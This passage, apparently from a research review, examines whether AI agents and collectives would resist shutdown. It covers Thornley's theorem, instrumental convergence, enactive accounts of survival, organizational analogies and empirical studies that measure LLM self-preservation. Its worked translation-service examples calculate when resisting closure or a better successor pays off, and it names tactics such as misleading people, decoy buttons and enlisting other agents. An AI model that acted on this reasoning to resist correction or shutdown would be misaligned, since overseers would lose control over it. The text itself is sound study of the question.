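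Training could also make resistance more likely, although this is an inference that none of these papers tested. A service trained to translate will probably prefer outcomes in which it translates, and in nearly all of those it is still running. Many random goals, such as a goal about the weather, would be met just as well if the service were shut down. The difference between random and trained goals therefore weakens the counting argument, but it does not show that a collective with a job would accept dismantling.

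### A button within reach

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) starts with an agent that already has preferences, or at least acts as if it does, rather than with random goals. He asks what this agent will do about its own shutdown button.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose that the probability of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects these probabilities and nothing else about the future. Thornley calls a set of possible futures with a probability for each a lottery, and his result holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

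- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would choose next, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries that it considers equally good.
- If it considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it considers X at least as good as Z.
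- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

If such an agent prefers what follows an unpressed button to what follows a pressed one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. The proof mostly consists of showing that the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press. The futures that follow an unpressed button are the same whichever action came first, except for the action itself, which the agent doesn't care about. Trying to prevent a press gives the agent a 90 percent chance of the future it prefers, compared with 50 percent if it does nothing.

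Thornley's theorem also covers agents that prefer what happens after the shutdown button is pressed, and such agents will try to get someone to press it. The theorem therefore gives reason to predict self-preservation only in agents that expect to do better by staying on, which is all the instrumental account requires.

An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would leave it alone, but Thornley argues that useful agents will often have one. Suppose an agent can live a short or a long life, discovers between zero and five facts in it, and always prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Each length has six possible outcomes, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare any two lotteries and has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts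 to the short one with three. Thornley shows that such an agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so it has a motive to interfere with the button in at least 30.

These motives don't all favor a longer life. If the agent ranks lives only by the number of facts discovered, it prefers the long life in 15 of the 30 pairs and the short one in the rest. It will tend to resist shutdown only to the extent that it expects a longer life to bring more facts, which a longer life normally would.

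### What resistance costs

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and resources, but Thornley argues that patient agents will often do so anyway. Suppose that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that it gains nothing from a day on which it discovers no facts. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up even more. Designers could make agents impatient, but that would also make them less useful.

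Whether resistance is worth the price depends on its chance of success. Suppose that the translation service counts every document equally. If it complies with a closure notice, it can translate 10,000 more documents before it closes. If it resists, it forfeits these, but it has a probability p of staying open and translating 100,000. It does better by resisting only if

100,000 × p > 10,000, that is, p > 0.1

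At p = 0.3, resistance gives the service an expected 30,000 documents, so it resists. At p = 0.05, resistance gives it only 5,000, so it complies. Staying open would be equally useful in both cases. This example illustrates Gallow's point about the billionaire with numbers. A collective's compliance with a shutdown is therefore not evidence that survival has no value to it.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that these costs would be lower for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion already assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer if we know nothing about what the agent wants. But a more capable translation service could be more likely to succeed, and raising p from 0.05 to 0.3 would change its decision even if its desires stayed the same.

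Whether resistance helps also depends on the exact goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The translation service shows why such an account matters, because resistance can promote one goal and hinder another even when both are about translating documents. If its goal is to translate at least 10,000 more documents, it is certain to succeed by complying, and resisting lowers its chances to p. If the goal is at least 50,000, it is certain to fail by complying, and resisting raises its chances from zero to p.

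### Other goals and the request itself

Suppose the service also values following its owner's wishes, and counts disobeying as equal to losing 25,000 documents. It now resists only if 100,000 × p − 25,000 exceeds 10,000, which raises the threshold for p from 0.1 to 0.35. At p = 0.3 it would comply, even though it values translation as much as before.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem ignores how a shutdown request can change an agent's preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog wants to eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. An AI agent's preferences might change in a similar way, because the request may be evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, and because an agent that respects human preferences would care whether it obeys or defies the request. Such an agent violates Thornley's condition that it does not care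 whether it has interfered with the button.

The evidence alone could change the service's decision. Suppose that p is 0.3 and the service takes the closure notice as a sign that nobody may need the later documents. If it assigns this a probability of q, resistance is worth 30,000 × (1 − q) documents, and the service should comply whenever q is above two-thirds.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still mislead people, build a decoy button or get other agents to block the real one. Enlisting other agents would be especially easy in a collective. The aversion might also be too weak. If staying open offered 1,000,000 documents instead of 100,000, an aversion equivalent to 25,000 documents would raise the service's threshold only from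 0.01 to 0.035, so the service would still resist at p = 0.05.

Thorstad answers that designers need to train this aversion only if their agents are otherwise inclined to ignore urgent requests. An agent that cares about what people want would not need a separate rule for every kind of button. This argument is more convincing for emergencies than for routine closures. Thorstad himself expects agents to honor an urgent, well-justified request more readily than an unexplained one in the middle of a task. Owners close most services without any emergency.

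### A goal that takes time

Clark defends the argument without relying on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down before it finishes achieves less of it. This follows from the goal itself, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Other things being equal, such an agent does better if people are less likely to shut it down.

Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and that an agent with an incentive won't necessarily act on it. If every way of reducing the risk of shutdown has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, the agent is left with what Clark calls "a regret". The translation service would be in this position at p = 0.05. Even when the incentive is worth acting on, an agent might do better by complying for now, influencing the people in charge or making itself indispensable than by resisting,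 depending on the drawbacks of each.

The argument also requires an agent that treats its goal as settled, meaning that it does not take human intervention as evidence that it has the wrong goal or is pursuing it badly. Thorstad's case against Thornley depends partly on agents that do take intervention as such evidence, so Thorstad and Thornley are discussing different kinds of agent. Clark agrees that an agent uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer to people, and says it is an open question how common agents with settled goals are.

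Defenders and critics also disagree about whether an agent has reason to keep its current goal. This matters for survival because, as Bostrom suggested, keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival for software agents. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, the translation service could let its owner give it a new goal without being irrational, even if it would then translate fewer documents.

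A reply quoted on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* grants little comfort from this. It argues that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, and so will want to protect those values. In symbols, such a system maximizes

E[Σₜ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Vₜ₀ is the value the system gives that state by its standards at the starting time, t₀. The reply gives three reasons to expect this: humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. These are reasons to expect developers to build such systems, not reasons to think that rationality requires them. A translation service of this kind would count a change of goal as a loss, because it would judge next year's work by how many documents it translated. A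 service that judged each day by whatever goal it had on that day would have no such reason to object.

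## Can survival that began as a means become an end?

For a translation service whose only goal is to translate as many documents as possible, staying open is just a means to that goal. If its owner also instructs it to treat staying open as a goal in itself, staying open becomes a final goal too, and the service has a reason to pursue it even when there is nothing left to translate. On the enactive account, survival is a norm, which is neither an instrumental nor a final goal.

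These cases differ in what would have to change for survival to stop mattering. If survival is a means, changing the goal it serves is enough. If it is a programmed final goal, someone has to delete the instruction. If it is an enactive norm, changing the system's goals makes no difference, because the system would still fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself. Neither side of the debate proposes using this difference as a test, but it follows from their definitions.

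A programmed wish to survive does not make a system precarious. If the hosting company promised to run the translation service free of charge forever, the owner's instruction would remain, and the service might still guard against closure. But nothing in it would deteriorate if it stopped working. A bacterium, by contrast, is precarious but presumably has no idea of survival as a goal. The norm and the goal can also differ within one person. A hunger striker's body needs food as much as anyone's, although she has put a political aim above her own survival.

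Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, similarly distinguish an "externally imposed value" from one that results from the conditions under which an agent persists. They point out that in simulations the experimenter often decides which states count as death, and an agent that reaches one starts a new episode. A designer could train such an agent to put avoiding those states ahead of almost every other goal, and it would still be in no danger of ceasing to exist.

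A wish to survive could lead a system to become precarious. The translation service might distrust its host's promise, move to another company and start covering its own costs. That arrangement would make it precarious, and it would remain so even if it lost the wish the next day.

### Habits that outlive their reasons

A system might also come to value survival for its own sake without anyone programming it to. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argues that means regularly turn into ends in human life, which he calls functional autonomy. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor keeps hoarding after he is rich. Allport describes the bond between the old motive and the new one as "historical, not functional", because the old motive explains how the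 new one began but no longer sustains it.

Some of Allport's evidence comes from experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it when full. In another study, an experimenter put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched to remove it. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than usual. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the faster pace after it ended.

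Much of this shows only that behavior can outlast its cause. Allport also mentions a mollusc that burrows in time with the tide and keeps doing so for several days after being moved to a laboratory. It would be odd to conclude that the mollusc now values burrowing for its own sake. The banker is a better example of a means becoming an end because he could find new ways to satisfy his longing, such as buying a boat. If the translation service kept restarting failed agents after its owner withdrew the job, it might be more like the mollusc than the banker.

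The psychologist William McDougall raised a good objection to theories of this kind. If practice turned means into ends, the most practiced habits should be the strongest motives, yet people normally walk and get dressed for some further reason. Allport accepts this and restricts his claim to activities that are still unfinished or imperfect. People are eager to drive while they are learning, but mostly drive to get somewhere once they are experienced. Art and science can hold someone's interest for a lifetime because nobody completes them.

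Applying this to survival gives a mixed answer. A service can perfect the routine of restarting a crashed agent, so by Allport's rule the routine should remain a mere tool. But survival itself is never finished, because there is always another day to get through, and that would make it a good candidate for a lasting motive. Allport was writing about people, who feel frustrated when something interrupts them, and his theory carries over to AI systems only by analogy. The nearest equivalent might be a system whose training consisted of tasks in which staying on always helped. Such training would reward valuing survival for its own sake just as much as valuing it for the task. (A language model could also pick up the wish by imitating human writing.)

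Allport describes adult motives as "self-sustaining", which makes them similar to the habits that Barandiaran and colleagues regard as candidates for enactive norms. But a motive that sustains itself may harm the person who has it, so a means that becomes an end can make survival less likely. One of Allport's examples is a businessman who has long been financially secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans.

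### Organizations with nothing left to do

Groups of people are a closer comparison for AI collectives. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world. He had once stood as a candidate for it. Michels writes in *Oligarchy* that the party's local representatives originally kept their ordinary jobs and received at most a small allowance. As the party grew, it needed full-time officials with legal and administrative skills, and it opened a school in Berlin to train them. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement and 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 had to return to manual labor.

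According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Michels expected party officials to put the party's survival before its principles because the party gave them their living. In Michels's words, the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". He used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their ideology suggested they would. They depended on the nation-state for their existence and could not risk defying it.

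On this explanation, the party needs no motive of its own. Its survival is a means for each official to keep a salary. Because so many of the people who run the party have this reason to protect it, the party behaves as if it valued survival. Michels may also have overestimated how far the party had strayed from its purpose. Max Weber, his mentor, questioned whether the interests of leaders and members had to conflict, and Drochon notes that many members preferred better living conditions to a revolution. If so, the leaders were partly following the members' goals when they gave up on revolution.

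The sociologist Robert Merton gives careers less weight. His *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) describes "displacement of goals", in which officials come to treat following the rules as an end in itself. His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US authorities refused Balchen his citizenship papers because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years. He had spent part of that time on Byrd's expedition, at an Antarctic base that the officials could not assume was American soil.

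Merton thinks a bureaucracy produces such results by trying to be reliable. It needs officials who will follow rules without supervision, so it encourages somewhat more devotion to rules than the work requires, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Pensions and promotion by seniority add to the effect. But Merton considers it "much too facile" to attribute officials' resistance to change simply to vested interests. He perhaps gives more weight to their pride in their craft, and also describes officials banding together when they feel threatened. They might withhold information from a new elected superior, or bring him more documents than he can sign.

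All these motives belong to the officials, so here too the bureaucracy needs no motive of its own. Merton's officials also come to value following the rules as an end, which is different from valuing survival. Such an official might resist an irregular order to close the office but carry out a properly signed one to the letter. Goal displacement could likewise make an AI collective easier to dismantle, if its members came to value following procedure as an end.

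An organization can also achieve its purpose and carry on. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later known as the March of Dimes, in 1938, and thousands of volunteers joined its campaign against polio. The foundation helped pay for the Salk vaccine, and in April 1955 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that the vaccine worked. The sociologist David Sills published a book about the volunteers in 1957, before the foundation announced what it would do next. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job.

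O'Connor first considered moving into mental health. The foundation eventually chose arthritis and birth defects, and in an oral history held by Columbia University, someone who had urged him to choose mental health could not explain the change. The foundation's leaders seem to have been more certain that it should continue than about what it should do, as one would expect if its survival had become an end. But Time's *Medicine* reported O'Connor's statement that the new plans had been "many years in the making", and an organization that could raise money and recruit thousands of people against one disease was obviously useful against others. Its survival may have remained a means to a broader goal, such as better public health. Concern for their careers might explain why paid staff wanted to continue, but not why volunteers did. Some volunteers may, like Allport's sailor, have come to enjoy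 the work they had taken up because of polio.

### The ones that are still here

Government agencies have a reputation for lasting forever. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) discusses the best-known evidence, political scientist Herbert Kaufman's comparison of US federal agencies in 1923 and 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies he counted had ended, or about 6 percent. That figure is low partly because many of the 421 were founded after 1923 and were counted only because they still existed in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15 percent had ended by 1973.

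Even 15 percent is probably too low for agencies in general, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 would appear in neither of Kaufman's lists. Lewis avoided this problem by following 426 agencies created from 1946 onward, and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended by the close of 1997. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of termination was highest about five years after an agency began, so a sample of old agencies includes only those that survived this period.

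These counts also depend on how one defines the end of an agency. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its functions continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

An agency may last because it has a strong legal basis and few opponents, rather than because it tries harder to survive. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination, because an agency's opponents get a chance to abolish it when they come to power. He also expects agencies created by statute to be harder to close, since closing them takes an act of Congress.

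Selection can fill a population with durable organizations without any of them wanting to last. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, list natural selection as one of four main views of organizations, along with others such as strategic choice. Suppose 1,000 translation services open at the same time. Half have long hosting contracts, and 5 percent of those still open close each year. The other half have short contracts, and their yearly closure rate is 20 percent. After ten years, about 299 of the first half and 54 of the second are left, so about 85 percent of the survivors have long contracts. Someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that translation services are good at staying alive, but the two groups differ only in the length of their contracts, which somebody else signed.

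If owners then copied the surviving services, the feature that helped them survive would spread. That feature could be a long contract, skill at earning money or a programmed wish to stay open, and an observer could not tell which from its spread. Selection also does not always favor resistance to closure. If owners preferred to copy services that had closed when asked, a design that accepted closure might spread faster than one that resisted it, even though each copy lasted less time.

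Selection explains how a feature became common, whereas the enactive account describes how a system is organized now. Evolution produced the bacterium's ability to find food, but if someone assembled an identical bacterium in a laboratory, it would need food just as much. By the same reasoning, a history of competition would not be enough to give a collective norms of its own, because that would depend on whether the collective had to keep itself going.

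### From vulnerability to control

Christov-Moore and colleagues reverse the instrumental argument, which usually starts with a goal and derives a reason to survive. They start with an agent that has to survive and derive a reason for it to seek control over its future. The agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its senses, its body or its way of choosing actions. Unless it counteracts the damage, it drifts toward a terminal state, from which it cannot recover. Since it also can't predict every danger it will face, they argue that it should keep many courses of action open.

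They call what such an agent seeks "empowerment", which roughly means how much its actions can affect its future states. If each action has a certain result, the usual measure in information theory is

empowerment = log₂ N

where N is the number of different states that the agent can bring about within a given time. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one that can reach two has 1 bit. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same result, so N is 1 and empowerment is zero. It is also zero if many things could happen but the agent's actions make no difference to which of them does.

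Suppose the translation service is losing money. With 120 credits left, it can hire specialists, advertise, change hosts or stop some of its agents, and by combining these it can reach eight situations within a week, which gives it an empowerment of 3 bits. With ten credits left, it can only stop some agents or carry on, so its empowerment has fallen to 1 bit while it is still running. A service that tried to keep its empowerment high would respond to its losses long before its reserve reached zero. Empowerment does not depend on any goal, whereas Turner and colleagues' measure of power averages over many possible goals.

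If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, an agent that needed to survive would have reason to acquire resources, learn about its surroundings and avoid depending on one supplier. Omohundro and Bostrom expected an agent with an arbitrary goal to use much the same means. Christov-Moore and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows that the need to survive described in the enactive account can also produce convergent instrumental goals. A collective that saved credits and copied itself to several hosts might be doing so to complete its task, or it might have no task beyond keeping itself going.

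Vulnerability alone does not give a system a drive to survive, which weakens the derivation. A candle in a draft is vulnerable but does nothing to stay lit. According to the paper, a self-producing agent "will be forced" to avoid breaking down, but a vulnerable agent that did nothing would break down. If the agents that remain are to be ones that protect themselves, something such as selection or a designer has to supply the drive. If a designer supplies it as a reward, survival might again be only a programmed goal.

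Having more options also doesn't always make an agent safer. If the translation service signed an exclusive ten-year contract with a reliable customer, it would give up many possible futures and probably survive longer. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that empowerment goes with safety "in expectation", and they have in mind agents that face unfamiliar dangers over long periods. A collective with a narrow job in a stable market might do better by accepting a few restrictions.

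Some of the evidence they cite shows that seeking options can lead an agent to protect itself, but the derivation requires the reverse, that an agent that needs to protect itself will seek options. Researchers built agents to keep the variety of their future actions and states as high as possible, and gave them no reward for staying alive. These agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored when it was not, because dying would have ended that variety.

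Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, though they suspect that agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also argue that agents that depend on one another have reason to keep one another's options open, which could lead to peer-preservation in a collective. But in one experiment they describe, both agents had to meet their own needs to survive, and an agent that could only observe its partner's needs did not help. It helped only when its own drive included those needs. A translation agent might therefore see another agent failing and do nothing, even if it would later need that agent's help.

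## Where do the two accounts predict different behavior?

Both accounts predict that the translation service will resist being dismantled, as long as its task is open-ended and nobody else would do it better. In the slump, its income falls to 70 credits a day. If it changes nothing, it closes after ten days, but if it stops three of its twelve agents, it can go on translating indefinitely. A service whose goal was to translate as much as possible would stop the three agents, and so would one that had to keep itself going. If someone then began dismantling the service by disabling its agents one by one, both would try to replace them.

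The predictions differ only when surviving and translating call for different actions. The predictions in the table below are inferences from the definitions of the two accounts, and no published work derives them for a collective. They concern three versions of the service:

- The goal-pursuer wants as many documents translated as possible, whoever translates them. It values staying open only as a means to that.
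- The survival-seeker has one final goal, which is to stay open.
- The self-maintainer has no goal about survival or translation. It would run down if it stopped working, and it counters whatever pushes its reserve or its members toward failure, but it does not look ahead.

The table assumes that the self-maintainer meets the enactive conditions for having norms, and that resistance is cheap and has some chance of success.

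| Case | Goal-pursuer (survival as a means) | Survival-seeker (survival as a final goal) | Self-maintainer (survival as an enactive norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is complete | Has no reason to resist | Resists | Looks for other income once its reserve starts to fall |
| A successor would translate 120,000 documents, against the service's 100,000 | Yields, and may help | Resists | Does nothing until its own income or members start to fail |
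| Survival requires abandoning translation for good | Translates until its reserve runs out, then closes | Abandons translation | Abandons translation, unless translating is part of what it keeps going |
| The host announces a shutdown, but nothing inside is failing | Resists | Resists | Ignores the announcement |
| The host replaces all members but keeps their relations | Accepts, if the newcomers share its goal and work as well | Depends on what it counts as itself | Accepts |
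| The host cuts the links, but the members keep running | Resists to the extent that output would fall | Depends on what it counts as itself | Tries to restore the links |
| The host pauses everything and later restores it | Accepts, unless the delay costs documents | Accepts, if it counts the restored service as itself | Carries on as usual until the pause |

The survival-seeker and the self-maintainer behave similarly when the task is complete or translation no longer pays. Evidence that a collective values survival as more than a means therefore does not by itself support the enactive account.

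Finishing its task also gives the goal-pursuer no reason to close. It might even resist closing if it was unsure that it had finished. If there is a 2 percent chance that 500 documents need correcting, and only this service could correct them, staying open would lead to ten more corrected documents on average than closing.

### A better successor

Suppose the owner plans to replace the service with one that would translate 120,000 documents in the time the present one needs for 100,000. The goal-pursuer prefers the future in which more documents are translated, even though it won't be there to translate them. By Thornley's theorem, it may even try to bring about its own shutdown, for example by handing over its files early or asking the owner to hurry. Neither of the other two versions would do that.

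Whether it yields depends on how much it trusts the successor. Suppose that the successor works with probability s and otherwise translates nothing. The goal-pursuer then yields only if

120,000 × s > 100,000, that is, s > 5/6

If the collective was 80 percent confident in its successor, it would resist the handover, and an observer could easily mistake its doubts for a wish to survive. It would also resist if the handover would lose more than 20,000 documents.

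Whether the service resists also depends on its exact goal. If it wants to do as much translating as possible itself, the successor's 120,000 documents don't advance that goal, and the service resists as if there were no successor. Survival is still only a means to its goal, but no other service can achieve that goal for it. Resistance to a better successor therefore doesn't show that survival is a final goal. Yielding is more informative, because a service that could have resisted but helped its successor instead probably did not value its own survival very highly.

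Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. But Thorstad notes that the models also stopped when the researchers simply explained how to comply, so the promise of a successor may not have been the reason.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed a test that allows for reasonable doubts about a successor. They show a model the same performance scores twice. The first time, the model plays the system in use, which faces replacement, and the second time it plays the candidate that would replace it. Any real costs of switching are the same in both roles, so a model that cares only about performance should give the same answer twice. The researchers count how often it doesn't:

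self-preservation rate = (scenarios in which the model says "keep" in the first role and "replace" in the second) / (all scenarios)

The goal-pursuer would score about zero on this measure, whether or not it judged the upgrade worthwhile. A model that answered at random would score 25 percent, but it would make the opposite reversal just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that the opposite reversal was extremely rare and that most of the 23 models they tested scored above 40 percent, so chance does not explain the results.

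A high rate could still have a cause other than a wish to survive. A model might reverse its position because its prompt gives it a new role, as a lawyer does when she changes clients. Migliarini and colleagues say that the rate captures revealed preferences, not underlying motivations. They also warn that a model can get a low rate by deferring to any challenger, even a worse one. The enactive account makes no specific prediction for this test, since a question about an upgrade does not make anything inside the system start to fail.

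### A notice and a fee

Suppose the host announces that it will delete the service in seven days. Income is still 100 credits a day and costs are still 90, so the reserve rises from 200 credits to 260 over the next six days. The self-maintainer is moving away from danger by the only signs it responds to, so it goes on translating until the host deletes it. The survival-seeker reads the notice and starts looking for another host. The goal-pursuer does the same if it has no successor.

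Now suppose the host makes no announcement but raises its charges, so that the service's costs go from 90 credits a day to 110. The reserve falls by ten credits a day and would last twenty days. The self-maintainer detects the trend and starts cutting costs or taking on more work, and so do the other two. An observer therefore learns little from the response to higher charges without also knowing how the service responds to a notice.

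A collective that fought the higher charges but ignored the deletion notice would fit the enactive account best, but it might also be a goal-pursuer that can't make use of notices. One could check this by announcing a change that affects only the work, such as a new file format starting next week. If the collective ignored that too, its failure to act on the deletion notice would be weak evidence for either account. If it prepared for the new format but not for the deletion, that would suggest it can plan ahead but doesn't do so to survive. This would be evidence against its being either a survival-seeker or a goal-pursuer, provided that resisting deletion would have served its aims on balance.

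An adaptive system can still have foresight, however. A service made up of language models might well treat a deletion notice as a tendency toward the edge of its viability set, which Di Paolo's definition would allow. With that much foresight, the self-maintainer would behave like the survival-seeker in most of the cases in the table. The enactive account therefore predicts indifference to an announced shutdown only for simple adaptive systems, and a collective that resisted one would not refute the account. Even a system without foresight might react to a notice indirectly, if customers heard about the closure and stopped sending work.

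### Giving up the work

Suppose that translation brings in only 70 credits a day, at one credit per document, and that the service can no longer cut agents. It can survive only by switching permanently to labeling images. The survival-seeker makes the switch. The goal-pursuer gains nothing from a future without translation, so it translates 700 documents in ten days and closes.

The difference is harder to see if the service can switch back and forth between labeling and translating. Suppose labeling brings in 100 credits a day, while costs remain at 90. A day of labeling then adds ten credits to the reserve and a day of translating removes twenty, so the goal-pursuer could alternate two days of labeling with one of translating indefinitely. On a labeling day, it would appear to have given up its task to stay alive. An observer could tell the two apart by watching what the service does with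 spare credits, since the goal-pursuer spends them on translating and the survival-seeker saves them.

The host might also offer to keep the service open if it accepts a new final goal. Bostrom considers the preservation of final goals "in a sense even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental motive, so the goal-pursuer should normally refuse. But Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent has reason to change its final goals, such as when others have preferences about what those goals are. If the host demanded only that the service put half its effort into a new goal, the goal-pursuer might expect to translate 50,000 documents by accepting and none by refusing, so it would accept for the sake of its old goal.

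### What has to last

If the host replaces the twelve agents one at a time, the self-maintainer's organization keeps running throughout, so the collective has nothing to resist. An individual agent might still object to its own replacement, but that would not be resistance by the collective. The goal-pursuer also accepts the exchange if the newcomers are good enough, because it mainly needs the goal to last.

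The survival-seeker's response depends on what it is trying to preserve. Its designers or its training would have determined whether "staying open" means preserving these particular agents, the saved files or the service under its present name. In the enactive account, neither can determine this, because Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own identity through its activity. What has to last therefore depends on which processes depend on one another.

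The goal-pursuer and the self-maintainer should differ most clearly when the host gradually cuts the links between agents. If the host cuts them all at once, no collective remains to resist, whatever the members do separately. For example, twelve agents might translate 100,000 documents as a team but only 90,000 in isolation. The goal-pursuer would repair a link if doing so would increase the total number of documents translated. The self-maintainer would also repair the links that its agents use to restart one another, because without them the group would gradually lose working agents.

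During ordinary work, those links also help with translation, since a crashed agent translates nothing. A better time to cut them is the last day of the last job, when the service is unlikely to need another restart before the work is done. The goal-pursuer would leave them broken, and the self-maintainer would repair them. (The survival-seeker would repair them too, if it wanted the team to last.)

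A pause is a less useful test, even though the accounts disagree about what it does. On a strict reading of the enactive account, the pause ends the collective. But nothing fails beforehand, so the self-maintainer has nothing to respond to, and once the pause begins it can't respond. For the goal-pursuer, what matters most is whether the host will restore it as promised. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host won't, its expected loss is 10,000 documents. The survival-seeker faces the same risk to its own survival. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents blocked the measure half as often when told they faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion. This does not favor either account, because all three versions have less to lose from a mild measure than from a drastic one.

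### Self-sacrifice

The enactive account can still hold if a system gives up its own existence. Living things sometimes do this, or risk it. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and people sometimes risk their lives for strangers. The account can explain such behavior because enactivists allow for norms other than biological survival, such as those of a habit or a way of life, and a system may have to violate one norm to meet another.

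When agents seem to sacrifice themselves, the larger collective may be maintaining itself. When the translation service stops three agents to save money, an observer who watched only those three might see them accept shutdown without complaint. But by stopping them, the collective is maintaining itself, as the enactive account predicts.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least if the self is a narrow one. An organism's genes, body and habits give it a particular form by constraining the flow of energy through it. In his view, the general tendency of entropy to increase drives the organism and leads it to vary and explore within these constraints. The organism resists pain and death because of the form it happens to have. Since that form is not the source of its activity, it can change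 or abandon the form without acting against what drives it. Kiefer compares devotion to one local structure above all else with cancer.

This is a good answer to the view that a living system must always defend its present form, but enactivists who adopted it would face two problems. Kiefer treats a growing fire as a pure illustration of life, whereas adaptivity was supposed to distinguish living things from flames. And if the basic drive of living things can lead them either to preserve themselves or to let go, then nothing a system does when threatened could count as evidence against Kiefer's account. Kiefer also thinks that digital computers can't support real motivation, because they work by suppressing the physical fluctuations that he thinks living agents use. If he is right, a translation service on ordinary hardware could never be a self-maintainer in the table's sense.

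Enactivists can accept self-sacrifice without going this far, but they then have to say, before anyone threatens a collective, which processes it keeps going. Otherwise they could explain resistance by a norm of survival and compliance by a norm nobody had mentioned before.

### The same behavior for different reasons

Di Paolo holds that behavior alone cannot show whether a system acts for itself. The table partly supports this view. A series of well-chosen cases could distinguish the goal-pursuer from the other two, but a self-maintainer with foresight and a survival-seeker that wanted its organization to last might behave the same way in every case.

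A system might also resist shutdown for a reason not listed in the table. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and concludes that they can't yet distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenarios trigger. In one of the studies, harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so a model that chose it may have been solving the problem it was given, without any concern for its own survival. Both studies also used acute threats, and neither tested for slower methods such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance. A collective that planned ahead might prefer those methods to open resistance, whether it valued survival as a means or as an end.

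Better comparisons can rule out some of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision, but the harm falls on the agent in one and on someone or something else in the other, such as another agent, a person or an ordinary tool. The owner of the translation service could run a similar test, proposing to save money either by closing the service or by removing a separate program that contributes just as many documents. The goal-pursuer would object equally to both, while the survival-seeker would object mainly to its own closure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, agents resisted the removal of an ordinary tool at least as often as their own. This suggests that self-preservation wasn't the main reason for resistance in that scenario, though the researchers caution that they cannot establish an agent's actual motives from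 the reasons it gives.

### Looking for a hidden signature

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a method called the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol for cases in which behavior looks the same. It is meant to distinguish survival as a final goal from survival as a means. An agent with the final goal chooses its actions to maximize

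E[Σₜ γᵗ × aliveₜ]

where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent still exists at time t and 0 if it doesn't, and γ gives less weight to later times. An agent for which survival is a means maximizes the same expression with the task reward rₜ in place of aliveₜ.

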